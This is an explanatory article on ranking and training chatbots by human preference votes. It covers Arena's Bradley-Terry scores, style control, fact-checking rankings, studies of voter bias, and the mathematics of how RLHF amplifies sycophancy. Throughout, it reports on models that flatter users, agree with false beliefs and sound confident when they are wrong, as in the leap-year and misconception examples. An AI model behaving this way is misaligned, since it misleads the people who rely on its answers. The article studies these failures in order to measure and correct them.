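# Ranking and training AI by popularity: how feedback loops can reward style over substance

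## What it means to rank and train AI by popularity

People often ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for things that have no answer key, such as a cover letter or an explanation of a clause in a lease. To compare models on such requests, researchers show people two answers and ask which they prefer. Developers also use these judgements in training, adjusting a model until it writes the sort of answer people tend to pick. Both practices use a popularity signal, meaning any measure of what people choose or like (votes, ratings, clicks, shares, return visits) used to rank or train a system.

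People may prefer an answer for its length, layout or tone. A developer who ranks and trains models on those preferences would then get answers with more of the preferred style, but not necessarily more accurate ones. If the resulting models influence later votes and training data, the error could grow. Critics made much the same argument about social media feeds that order posts by clicks and shares. This outcome is not certain in either setting, because people also value accuracy.

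Suppose someone asks two chatbots whether 1900 was a leap year. The first replies in one line that it was not, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The second compliments the question, states under a heading that every fourth year is a leap year, and wrongly concludes that 1900 was one. The person half remembers the rule about every fourth year, finds the second answer more thorough, and votes for it. Choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt is called a preference vote. The vote can raise a chatbot's score on a leaderboard and help train the next model.

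### From a vote to a leaderboard score

The best-known leaderboard of this type is Arena, which UC Berkeley researchers opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and which was later called LMArena. A visitor types any question and gets answers from two unnamed models, side by side. The visitor can keep chatting with both models before voting for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting. Votes that people cast once they know the names do not count towards the official rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

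Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave three reasons for this design in *Chatbot Arena*. A crowd of strangers will not agree on a grading scheme, but each person can say which of two answers is better. A fixed set of test questions can leak into training data and spoil the test, whereas visitors keep supplying new questions. For many complex tasks, they argued, a definitive right answer is hard or impossible to establish.

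A pile of votes is not yet a ranking, because a model that has met only weak opponents will have a flattering win rate. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, deals with this by giving each competitor a single score, *s*, such that the gap between two scores predicts how often one competitor beats the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

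Arena displays its scores on a scale borrowed from chess, which replaces *e* with 10 and divides the gap by 400:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

If one model has a score of 1,500 and another has 1,400, the higher-scoring model should win about 64 of every 100 votes between them. The gap of 100 divided by 400 is 0.25, 10 to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is about 0.64. The expected number of wins rises to about 76 in 100 with a lead of 200 points, and to about 91 with a lead of 400.

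A computer finds the scores that make the votes people cast as probable as possible. The leap-year vote raises the friendly chatbot's score a little and lowers the terse chatbot's, and the change is larger if the friendly chatbot was expected to lose. Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. It first used Elo, the chess rating system, which gives recent games more weight than old ones. It switched to this method in December 2023, reasoning that most models, unlike chess players, do not improve between games.

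The formula's predictions depend only on the gaps between scores. Adding 50 points to every model would change no prediction, so a score of 1,500 by itself does not measure quality. The formula also gives each model a single score, which combines all the reasons voters had for their choices. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard with 1,527 points, Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520, and the fifteenth model had 1,493. By the formula, the leader should beat the runner-up in 51 votes out of 100 and the fifteenth model in 55.

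With scores this close, small habits can change a model's rank. A habit that raises a model's share of votes against an equal opponent from 50 in 100 to 52 adds about 14 points to its score. That is twice the gap between first and second place, and enough to lift the fifth-placed model, Claude Opus 5.5, into second. Arena's default view already adjusts for length and formatting, so only a habit that this adjustment misses would have that effect.

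Collecting more votes would not remove such an advantage either. Each score has a margin of error, and Arena publishes each model's rank with the best and worst ranks that the margins allow. According to figures collected in LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon led Claude Opus 5.5 by 8.5 points on the 22 October leaderboard, with roughly 10,000 votes each, and their 95% intervals still overlapped. Another 100,000 votes would narrow the intervals, but the scores would still reflect any leaning that most voters share, only more precisely.

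### The size and business of Arena

Arena collected 4,700 valid votes in its first week in 2023 and had about 240,000 by January 2024. Its text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes. The company also runs leaderboards for images, video, web search and programming. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes in total.

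Arena is also a business now. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) traced its revenue to a paid service that gives AI labs and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. That service reached an annualised $100 million in revenue within eight months. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, up from $1.7 billion in January (HedgeCo.Net, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Arena thus ranks models made by some of the labs that buy its evaluations.

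Arena no longer relies on preference alone. In July 2026 it launched a ranking that also accounts for factual accuracy, and in October it launched an index of how reliably AI agents behave in real work sessions.

### From a vote to a training signal

Developers may also use the leap-year vote to improve their models. Arena tells visitors in *How It Works* that "We share some of your feedback with model developers" so that the developers can build better models. Developers also pay people to compare answers, and collect ratings inside their own products. Using these judgements to train models is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

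The process begins with a large set of prompts, each with two answers and a record of which one a person chose. From these the developer trains a reward model, which is typically a language model that the developer has altered to put out a single number instead of text. It takes in a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a score *r*(*x*, *y*). The formula that links scores to votes is Bradley-Terry again:

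$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y_1) - r(x,\,y_2))}}$$

Training on each vote raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score. A gap of about 0.58 on this scale predicts a 64% chance of being the preferred answer, just as a gap of 100 points does on Arena's. A leaderboard gives the friendly chatbot a single overall score, whereas a reward model scores individual answers, such as the chatbot's leap-year answer, including answers that no person has read. It bases those scores on features that went along with being chosen in the past. If headings and compliments often did, a new answer with headings and compliments will score well.

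Next comes the reinforcement learning. The chatbot in training writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This repeats over a great many prompts. Developers normally subtract a penalty when the chatbot drifts far from the model it started as, because the reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike the text it learned from. How hard the process pushes towards high scores is its optimisation pressure. A gentle push leaves the chatbot much as it was, and a hard one turns up whatever the reward model scores highly, mistakes included. (Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on the votes, but the votes still set the direction.)

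Developers can also use votes to choose between finished models. Before a release, a lab may enter several versions on Arena under codenames to see which one people prefer. Google tested its image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image this way under the name "Nano Banana". No training takes place at that point, but choosing the most popular version also optimises for popularity.

In a case from October 2026, Arena used its users' votes both to train image generators and to rank them. It trained the models on 5 million votes, together with scores based on explicit written criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's live leaderboard for image generation, but because the training also used written criteria, we can't tell how much the votes contributed to its rise.

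### Engagement ranking

Social media companies sorted posts by popularity well before chatbots arrived. In engagement ranking, the system estimates the probability that a user will click, reply to, share or keep watching each post. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has set, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first.

The weights matter as much as the predictions. Suppose a company counts a like as 1 and a reply as 10. A holiday photograph that 20% of viewers would like and 1% would reply to scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. A provocative remark that 8% would like and 5% would reply to scores 0.08 + 0.50 = 0.58, so it appears above the photograph in the feed, although fewer than half as many people would like it.

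Leaderboards, reward models and feeds work in similar ways. People make choices, a statistical model learns to predict those choices, and somebody uses the predictions to decide what to promote. A voter on Arena knows that she is judging two answers, but a person scrolling through a feed is mostly not judging anything, and an angry reply counts as much as a grateful one. In all three systems, correctness affects the predictions only to the extent that people notice it and care about it when they choose.

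### Style, substance and correctness

Whether popularity misleads depends on whether people are responding to style or substance. Style covers the features of an answer that can change while its claims stay the same, such as length, formatting, tone and apparent confidence. Substance is what the answer claims or does, judged by whether the claims are correct and whether the answer does the task. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, compares two imaginary models. One writes excellent code and accurate facts in terse replies, while the other is weaker on correctness but writes long, flowery, well-formatted replies. The paper gives no single answer to which model is better.

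Style and substance are not always easy to separate. An answer could give a railway timetable as a paragraph or as a table. The times are the same, so by the definition above the table improves only the style. Yet a traveller who skims the paragraph may miss the Sunday exception and wait for a train that isn't running, so a vote for the table is reasonable. Because style can make an answer more useful, rewarding it is a problem only when it wins votes over better substance, or when a tidy table makes readers less likely to suspect that the times are wrong.

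Confidence is harder to classify because it can be either substance or style. A stated degree of certainty is substance because it can be checked: over many forecasts of a 70% chance of rain, it should rain about 70 times in 100. An assured tone that adds no such claim is style, but readers tend to take it as a sign that the writer knows, so it can mislead them when the writer does not. In current models, tone can be a very poor guide to knowledge. In a March 2026 test, Arena put questions with nonsensical premises to more than 80 models, and the rate at which a model clearly challenged the premise ranged from 2% to 91%. Models that did not push back could produce confident, detailed answers to questions that have no valid answer. The same tone would do no harm in a correct answer to a sensible question, and it would spare the reader some needless hedging.

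Some answers are long because they show their reasoning. Their extra words are mostly claims, such as that one step follows from another or that a case does not apply, and a reader can use them to find a mistake. Cutting them would remove some of the substance. If an editor could halve an answer without removing a claim, the extra length was style. Li and colleagues ran into this problem in their own analysis. Step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, so a statistical link between length and votes does not establish that people were voting for length.

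Popularity is also different from correctness, since it describes what people choose and not whether an answer is right. The two may be closely related, but a single vote doesn't show whether they coincided. In a conference presentation of the project, Chiang and colleagues included a sample battle in which one answer had misread the question and the other was, in their note, "Correct, well organized". The user chose the second answer, which was the right choice, but the leaderboard records only the click, which doesn't show whether the user was responding to the answer's correctness or its organisation.

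The same presentation called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". That seems about right for a birthday poem, since being liked is most of what makes one good. It is wrong for the leap-year question, because 1900 was not a leap year even if many people would be satisfied to hear that it was. Most requests fall somewhere between these two examples, and a fair amount of the disagreement over popularity is about how many are close to each.

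### A fixed bias and a feedback loop

A bias in the votes need not get worse. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley-Terry calculation and began counting the votes in May. The preference for the left does little harm, because Arena can subtract it once it has been measured and developers cannot train a model to appear on the left.

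A developer can train a model to write longer answers. This can lead to a feedback loop, in which a ranking changes the votes, data, audience or competitors that the next ranking depends on. Rival labs might copy the winning model's style, or its answers might end up in other models' training data. Voters might come to expect that style, and people who dislike it might stop voting.

A feedback loop can still level off. If a habit earns a model 10 undeserved points in the first round of training and voting, and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the advantage grows from 10 to 15, then 17.5, then 18.75, and never passes 20. If each round instead added the full 10, the advantage would grow for as long as the rounds continued. The strength of a loop therefore matters as well as its existence. There is little dispute that votes have some influence on later models. In June 2025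 LMArena told its users that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained" and which ones labs release, though a company that sells evaluations has reason to stress its influence.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Votes might be a decent guide to the quality of answers, but a worse one once people design answers to win them.

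### The argument in four claims

The case against ranking and training AI by popularity combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence. For example, voters could lean towards style without training strengthening that bias, and training could strengthen it in one model without the effect carrying over to the next.

1. Votes favour style. People give extra credit for length, formatting, tone or confidence, and some of the time this is enough to put a worse answer ahead of a better one.
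2. Training enlarges the bias. A model that developers optimise on votes ends up with more of the favoured features than the people who voted would have asked for.
3. Models learn to persuade where judges cannot check. When a person is unable to tell whether an answer is right, training on that person's approval improves how right the answer seems, and may leave its correctness where it was or lower it.
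4. The results feed back. Popular models change the voters, the training data and the rival models, so that the next round of ranking and training starts from a larger bias than the last.

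## Whether voters reward style over correctness

The friendly chatbot in the leap-year example won its vote with a wrong answer that looked thorough. To find out how common such votes are, researchers have searched past votes for features associated with winning, and have checked answers for errors to see whether people chose the accurate ones. Vote records are plentiful, and in them people tend to favour longer, more heavily formatted and more cheerful answers. Showing how often this makes a worse answer win is harder, because researchers must first establish which answer was worse.

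### How Arena separates style from a model's score

Arena estimates the pull of style with a method it calls style control, which Li and colleagues presented in August 2024. The ordinary Bradley-Terry calculation explains each vote by the gap between two models' scores. Style control adds four terms to that gap, one for each way in which the answers differ in style:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

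*z*₁ is the difference in length, counted in tokens (the words and word fragments that models write). The other three *z* terms are the differences in headings, bold text and list items. Each *γ* is a weight that measures how strongly the corresponding difference affects votes. The computer estimates the weights and the models' scores together.

Twenty extra tokens are hardly noticeable in an answer of 500, but they double an answer of 20. The calculation therefore divides the difference by the two answers' combined length:

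$$z_1 = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}\right)$$

For responses of 520 and 500 tokens, the fraction is 20/1,020, or about 0.02. For responses of 40 and 20 tokens, it is 20/60, or about 0.33. The normalising step rescales each feature by how much it varies from battle to battle, so that the weight on length can be compared with the weight on headings.

Because each model takes part in many battles, the calculation can separate the effect of answer length from the model's own strength. The length weight goes up if models tend to win when their answers are longer, but if a model wins just as often with short answers, those wins count toward its own score. The resulting score estimates how the model would do if its answers matched its rivals' in length and formatting. Outsiders can repeat the calculation because Arena has released its ranking code and sets of votes.

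Length mattered far more than formatting. The original version of the post, *Does style matter?* (2024) by LMSYS, the research group then running the leaderboard, gives length a weight of 0.249, list items 0.031, headings 0.024 and bold text 0.019. Between equally strong models, an answer longer by one standard deviation, a typical amount on the measure above, would win about 56 votes in 100. That advantage equals 43 points on Arena's scale, compared with about 5 for a similar surplus of list items. When the researchers left length out of the calculation, the weight on list items rose to 0.111, probably because answers with many list items also tend to be long.

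The adjustment left the top two places in the 2024 rankings unchanged but changed the order below them. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from sixth place to eleventh, and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from sixth to eighteenth. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth, and its older Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second into a tie for first, while GPT-4o-mini dropped from fourth to eleventh. Before the adjustment, the two small models had ranked level with much larger ones, as one would expect if they had learned the larger models' presentation without all of their ability.

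Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). But in August 2025 Arena left style control off its ranking of models that search the web, after noticing that style affected those votes differently.

The pull of each feature also seems to vary with the voters, the questions and the models. Huang and colleagues ran a small arena of their own in October 2026, with ten models that AI agents had trained and one from the chip maker NVIDIA for reference. They fitted the same four weights to each of two rounds of voting, and set them beside the 2024 values from Arena:

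| Difference between the answers | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

In the first round, lists and bold text influenced votes more than length did, and in the second, bold text had no effect. These estimates are rough because the rounds had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes. The 95% interval for length in the first round, for example, runs from just below zero to 0.37. But the weight on lists was well above Arena's old figure in both rounds, so the finding that length outweighs formatting may hold for Arena's voters in 2024 but not for voters in general.

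### Length, waiting time and tone

Without any adjustment, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes in the first round of Huang and colleagues' experiment. Its share rose from 57% when it was only slightly longer to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Some of the voters were attending a research conference on language models, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation. But several of the losing models often wrote very short answers. A fifth of the lowest-rated model's answers were under 150 characters, and a reader could reasonably have found many of those incomplete.

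Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, found a similar pattern among users of its own leaderboard, 89% of whom have a college degree. In its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer that was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The same users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI guesses that people take the delay as a sign of deeper thought. If so, they are judging answers by a delay that does nothing to improve them. Scale AI also cautions that something it did not measure could explain the link.

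Tone seems to matter as well. In April 2025 Arena had a language model sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the win rate expected from a 100-point lead. Neutral answers lost to every tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers probably beat them because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and are pleased when it does. When Arena adjusted for tone, emojis and formatting, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Anthropic's plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

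None of these figures measures whether the winning answers were less accurate. An answer may sound cheerful because the model solved the problem, so voters who prefer cheerful answers may be choosing correct ones.

### Checking the claims in the answers

To account for factual accuracy, Arena launched a ranking in July 2026 that relies on checking answers for false statements. Visitors have to switch it on, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026).

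Arena starts with a random sample of battles. Its software breaks each answer into single claims and keeps those that a web search could settle, such as a president's age but not a judgment of the president's performance. AI search agents then look up each claim and estimate the probability that it is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using claims it has already verified, so that about 80% of the claims given an 80% probability should be true.

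Next, Arena averages the probabilities within each answer and compares the two averages, *p̄*. The gap between them produces a result for the battle:

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\bar p_A - \bar p_B)/T}}$$

A result of 0.5 means a tie, and a result near 1 means a clear win for A. Arena sets the constant *T* so that these results vary about as much as people's votes do.

If only one answer makes checkable claims, the battle counts as a tie when those claims are true on the whole, and as a loss for that answer when they are false. A model therefore can't lose on accuracy by keeping quiet. It would lose votes, though, and the votes remain the larger part of the ranking. Arena looks for the set of scores *s* that makes the following total as small as possible:

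$$\text{Loss}(s) = 0.75 \times \text{Loss}_{\text{votes}}(s) + 0.25 \times \text{Loss}_{\text{facts}}(s) + \text{a small penalty}$$

Each loss measures how badly the scores predict one kind of result. Scores that predicted every vote but none of the accuracy results would have a high accuracy loss, so the calculation would adjust them to balance the two losses. Arena expects that, at a weight of 25%, neither an inaccurate model nor an accurate but unhelpful one could reach the top.

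By the time of the launch, Arena had labelled more than 2 million claims, about 1.3 million of them from some 130,000 ordinary text battles. It found only a weak positive correlation between how much people liked a model and how accurate its claims were. Giving accuracy more weight tended to raise OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok models in the ranking or leave them where they were. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models stayed level or fell, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell a long way. These were last summer's models, and most of the companies have released newer ones since.

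Nearly every company's models had become more popular with each release, but only OpenAI's had also become steadily more accurate. Google's most accurate models were still the older Gemini 2.5 series. Developers can evidently make a chatbot more popular without making its claims more accurate, which is worrying for anyone who relies on votes.

A weak correlation does not mean that people prefer falsehoods. The accuracy score ignores whether an answer addresses the request, so a model that refuses to answer anything gets a perfect score. Voters may reasonably have preferred a model that writes better code or follows instructions more closely. Arena also calls its fact-checking "very pedantic". It suggests that people would choose a sparse answer that is entirely true over a rich one that is 90% true only if the stakes were extremely high. AI systems do the fact-checking, and they make mistakes.

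### How often a vote could turn on a falsehood

The answers in ordinary text battles made five checkable claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true. If false claims were scattered at random, an answer with five claims would have a 0.87^5, or about 50%, chance of containing no errors. Two such answers would both be free of errors in about 25% of battles and would both contain at least one error in another 25%. In the remaining 50%, the voter would choose between an answer with a false claim and an answer without one.

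In practice errors cluster, because a chatbot that starts from a wrong premise often gets several things wrong in a row. If errors clustered completely, every answer would be entirely true or entirely false. In that case 13% of answers would be false, and exactly one of the two answers would be false in about 23% of battles (2 × 0.13 × 0.87). The real share of such battles for answers of this length is probably between 23% and 50%. Across all votes it would be lower, since in about a quarter of battles neither answer made a checkable claim.

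Many of these errors would be too small to matter, such as a date that is off by a year in an otherwise correct history of a bridge. But the arithmetic shows that errors in current models' answers are not rare, so voters have chances to miss them. Longer answers are a particular concern because every added claim is another chance to be wrong. In battles where the models could search the web, answers made nearly ten checkable claims each, and 89% of the claims were true. On the same assumption of random errors, about 69% of answers with ten claims would contain a false one, even though the individual claims were slightly more reliable. Arena notes that a long answer full of facts can look comprehensive and win the vote while introducing mistakes.

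Arena's correlation compares whole models, so it doesn't show how often individual voters picked the less accurate of two answers. Experiments in which the researchers know the right answer give more direct evidence of this.

### When the researchers know which answer is right

One such experiment was about sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) collected 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they prepared a message in which a user states the misconception and asks for a comment, with one reply that corrected the user and explained why and another that agreed convincingly. When the user thought the sun looks yellow from space, for instance, the agreeable reply claimed that NASA's cameras have special filters that make the sun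 appear white.

Five crowd-workers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each agreeable reply as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. But the workers were judging somebody else's misconception, and people may find it harder to vote against their own.

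Sharma and colleagues also looked for the same leaning in 15,000 ordinary preference votes that Anthropic had collected to train its models. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful, polite or in line with the user's beliefs. A statistical model estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning when the others stayed the same. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of winning, and truthfulness also raised the chance. Both effects were small, since no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

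People can also miss errors because of how an answer sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo instructed language models to write more or less assertively, then asked crowd-workers to mark the mistakes in the results. The workers found fewer factual errors in the assertive answers. When the researchers carefully checked answers themselves, they found that the workers had missed errors in general and were more likely to miss them when the writing was assertive. The workers had been asked to find mistakes, not to say which answer they liked, so the effect of style went beyond taste.

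Both experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. Today's models make fewer obvious mistakes, which should help voters, but the mistakes that remain are probably harder to spot. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that voters are least reliable when mistakes are hard to spot.

### Attractive faces

Most features of style are at least sometimes useful to a reader, so it is hard to call a preference for them a mistake. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), a study of image generators, avoids this problem by examining facial attractiveness, which has no bearing on the task. The researchers asked 47 people to rank sets of four portraits and told them that AI had generated all of the images, although half were real photographs. They asked some participants to rank the images by quality and fidelity, and others by aesthetic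 preference. Afterwards, the participants rated how attractive each face was.

The researchers first compared the real photographs only with one another, since differences in fidelity among them should have been small. Participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive. This held under both instructions, although the effect was weaker among participants asked to judge quality.

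The researchers then used the participants' choices to simulate 10,000 leaderboards. When less attractive real faces competed against more attractive generated ones, the generated images finished about 124 points ahead, a lead that normally corresponds to winning two out of three votes. The lead was still 117 points among participants told to judge fidelity, so changing the question did little to correct the ranking. When somewhat more attractive real faces competed against less attractive generated ones, the two groups scored almost the same.

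The simulation probably overstates the effect on a real leaderboard. The researchers chose faces far apart in attractiveness, with average ratings of 34 and 68 out of 100, and most requests to an image generator are not for portraits. Good lighting and focus may also have made some photographs look both sharper and more flattering. Still, a company could raise its image model's rating by making every face prettier, and a customer who wanted an accurate picture of an ordinary person would be worse off. The researchers also found this preference in reward models trained on people's choices.

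### Surge AI's audit of 500 votes

Surge AI reviewed 500 votes from Arena's leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters skim for two seconds and then reward length, bold text and emojis. In one of its examples, voters preferred an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area (117 square inches versus about 64). In another, the winning answer placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

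Surge sells human ratings and evaluations to AI developers, so it stands to gain if they lose faith in free public votes. This is a reason to look closely at the headline figure, though it does not make the examples wrong. The post does not explain how Surge sampled the votes or who judged them. Two people who each picked an answer by tossing a coin would disagree about 50% of the time, so Surge's result, taken literally, would mean that Arena's votes contain almost no information about quality as Surge's judges see it.

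An earlier check by Arena's founders had a very different result. For their 2024 paper on the leaderboard's design, Chiang and colleagues had experts judge battles between GPT-4 Turbo and weaker models. The experts agreed with the public's votes 72% to 83% of the time, and with each other about 79% to 90% of the time. Agreement is easier when one model is clearly stronger, so it would probably be lower for today's closely matched leaders. The founders also have an interest in the votes being reliable, but even they attributed the gap between the public and the experts mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, which is a milder version of Surge's complaint.

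Surge's claim that voters don't read is partly testable. Huang and colleagues threw out votes from people who had not had time to read both answers, along with other suspect votes. These checks removed 23% of votes in their first round and 9% in their second. Voters did notice glaring faults, rejecting an off-topic answer in 100 of 102 cases. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users whose voting patterns look arbitrary, although Surge wrote that it has no quality control. This kind of filter would catch somebody who clicks at random, but not a sincere voter who believes the confident answer about the cake pan.

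### Why length and popularity can go with quality

Arena defends rewarding style for much the same reason as in the timetable example, and its only concern is that good presentation may hide errors. On this view, removing all credit for style would make the ranking worse, because a clear explanation and a muddled one would get equal credit whenever they made the same claims.

Style control could also remove credit for substance, because it relies on votes for answers whose lengths were not randomly assigned. Suppose a chatbot writes long answers on subjects it knows well and short, vague ones on subjects it doesn't. Its long answers would win because they were better, but the calculation would attribute some of those wins to length, and the chatbot would lose points it deserved. Style control could equally leave credit for style in place, because the four terms do not count flattery or an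 assured tone, and a model that wins votes in these ways keeps the points. LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that its analysis was observational and said it hoped to run randomised trials. In such a trial, researchers might write a short and a long version of an answer, both making the same claims, and randomly choose which one each voter sees.

There is also good evidence that the models people prefer are often the more capable ones. Huang and colleagues compared their voters' ratings with 12 benchmarks, which are tests with set questions and fixed scoring. Across the ten models that the AI agents had trained, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Adjusting for style barely changed this figure. The correlation with GPQA, a difficult science test, was 0.77, and it would have been weak if style had decided most of the votes. With only ten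 models these numbers are imprecise, but chance alone would rarely produce a correlation above about 0.65.

The agreement did not hold for competition mathematics. Ratings were almost unrelated to scores on one contest and weakly negatively correlated with scores on another. The model that scored best on the first contest ranked eighth out of ten with voters. Style was only part of the reason. The model also reasoned at such length before answering that it sometimes ran out of space, and people then received a short or forced answer.

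The questions people ask can also be too easy to show differences in ability. Scale AI compared versions of Claude that reasoned at length before replying with versions that answered at once. The reasoning versions did better on hard prompts. But most prompts on Scale AI's leaderboard needed no more than a high school or undergraduate education, and on those the extra reasoning made little difference, so it hardly affected the ranking. When both answers to an easy question are correct, voters have little left to judge except the writing.

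## How training enlarges a small bias in the votes

Suppose a developer's raters compare a reply that confirms a user's false belief with one that corrects it, and they pick the agreeable reply 62% of the time. A model trained on these choices can end up agreeing with false beliefs far more than 62% of the time. RLHF repeatedly makes high-scoring answers more probable, so even a small advantage in score adds up.

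In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training enlarges a bias of this kind. They studied sycophancy, but their main results hold for any measurable feature of an answer, including length and a cheerful tone.

### How a reward changes a model's answers

RLHF starts from a base model, which here means the chatbot as it was before any training on votes. If training finds the best possible trade-off between a high reward and the penalty for drifting away from the base model, the trained model gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with this probability:

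$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. The number *β* is the optimisation pressure, which is high when the drift penalty is weak. Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In an invented example, raters choose the agreeing reply 62% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a reward advantage of ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. Suppose that 30% of the base model's answers to a prompt agree with the user's false belief, the other 70% correct it, and every agreeing answer's reward is 0.5 higher than every correcting answer's. At a pressure of 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72. The odds rise from 30 to 70 to about 82 to 70, so the share of answers that agree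 rises from 30% to about 54%.

| Optimisation pressure | Factor applied to the odds of agreement | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 41% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 54% |
| 4 | 7.39 | 76% |
| 8 | 54.6 | 96% |

The raters' preference is the same 62% in every row. If the base model had agreed half the time, a pressure of 1 would have produced agreement in 62% of answers, matching the raters. Any higher pressure would have made the model more one-sided than they were.

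Developers can also apply pressure without changing the model. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With four samples in the same illustration, an agreeing answer wins unless all four are corrections. The chance of agreement is therefore 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, the same as at a pressure of 4.

This last result doesn't depend on the size of the raters' bias. A 51% preference would also give 76%, because best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer however small its lead. Real scores overlap, so a tiny bias would usually matter less. In general, if a fraction *U* of the base model's answers score no higher than a given answer, best-of-N multiplies that answer's probability by *N* × *U*ᴺ⁻¹. With four samples, an answer that outscores 90% of the others becomes 2.9 times as likely, and a median answer becomes half as likely.

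### When a habit grows and when it shrinks

Shapira and colleagues' central theorem gives the exact change in any feature of the answers. Let *g* be 1 if an answer agrees with a false belief and 0 if it does not. The change in the average of *g* is:

$$\text{change in } g = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\left(g,\; e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Here it compares agreement with the exponential of the reward, across the answers that the base model would give. For a yes-or-no feature that appears in a share *p* of those answers, the theorem becomes:

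$$\text{change in share} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

The terms *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the averages of *e*^(βr) among the agreeing and the correcting answers, respectively. With the reward for correction set at 0, the illustration at pressure 2 gives 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1), or 0.36. Dividing by *Z* (1.52) gives 0.24, so the share of agreeing answers rises from 30% to 54%.

Under the same formula, training also amplifies a mild preference for the truth. If raters had chosen the correcting reply 62% of the time, *m*₁ − *m*₀ would be negative, and training would cut agreement from 30% to about 14% at pressure 2 and 5% at pressure 4.

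Amplification is also small when the base model almost never gives the bad answer, because *p*(1 − *p*) is then close to zero. A model that agrees with a false belief in 1% of its answers would do so in about 7% at pressure 4, a rise of 6 percentage points, compared with 46 for the earlier model. This gives some protection on subjects that a model knows well, though the bad answer still becomes seven times as common.

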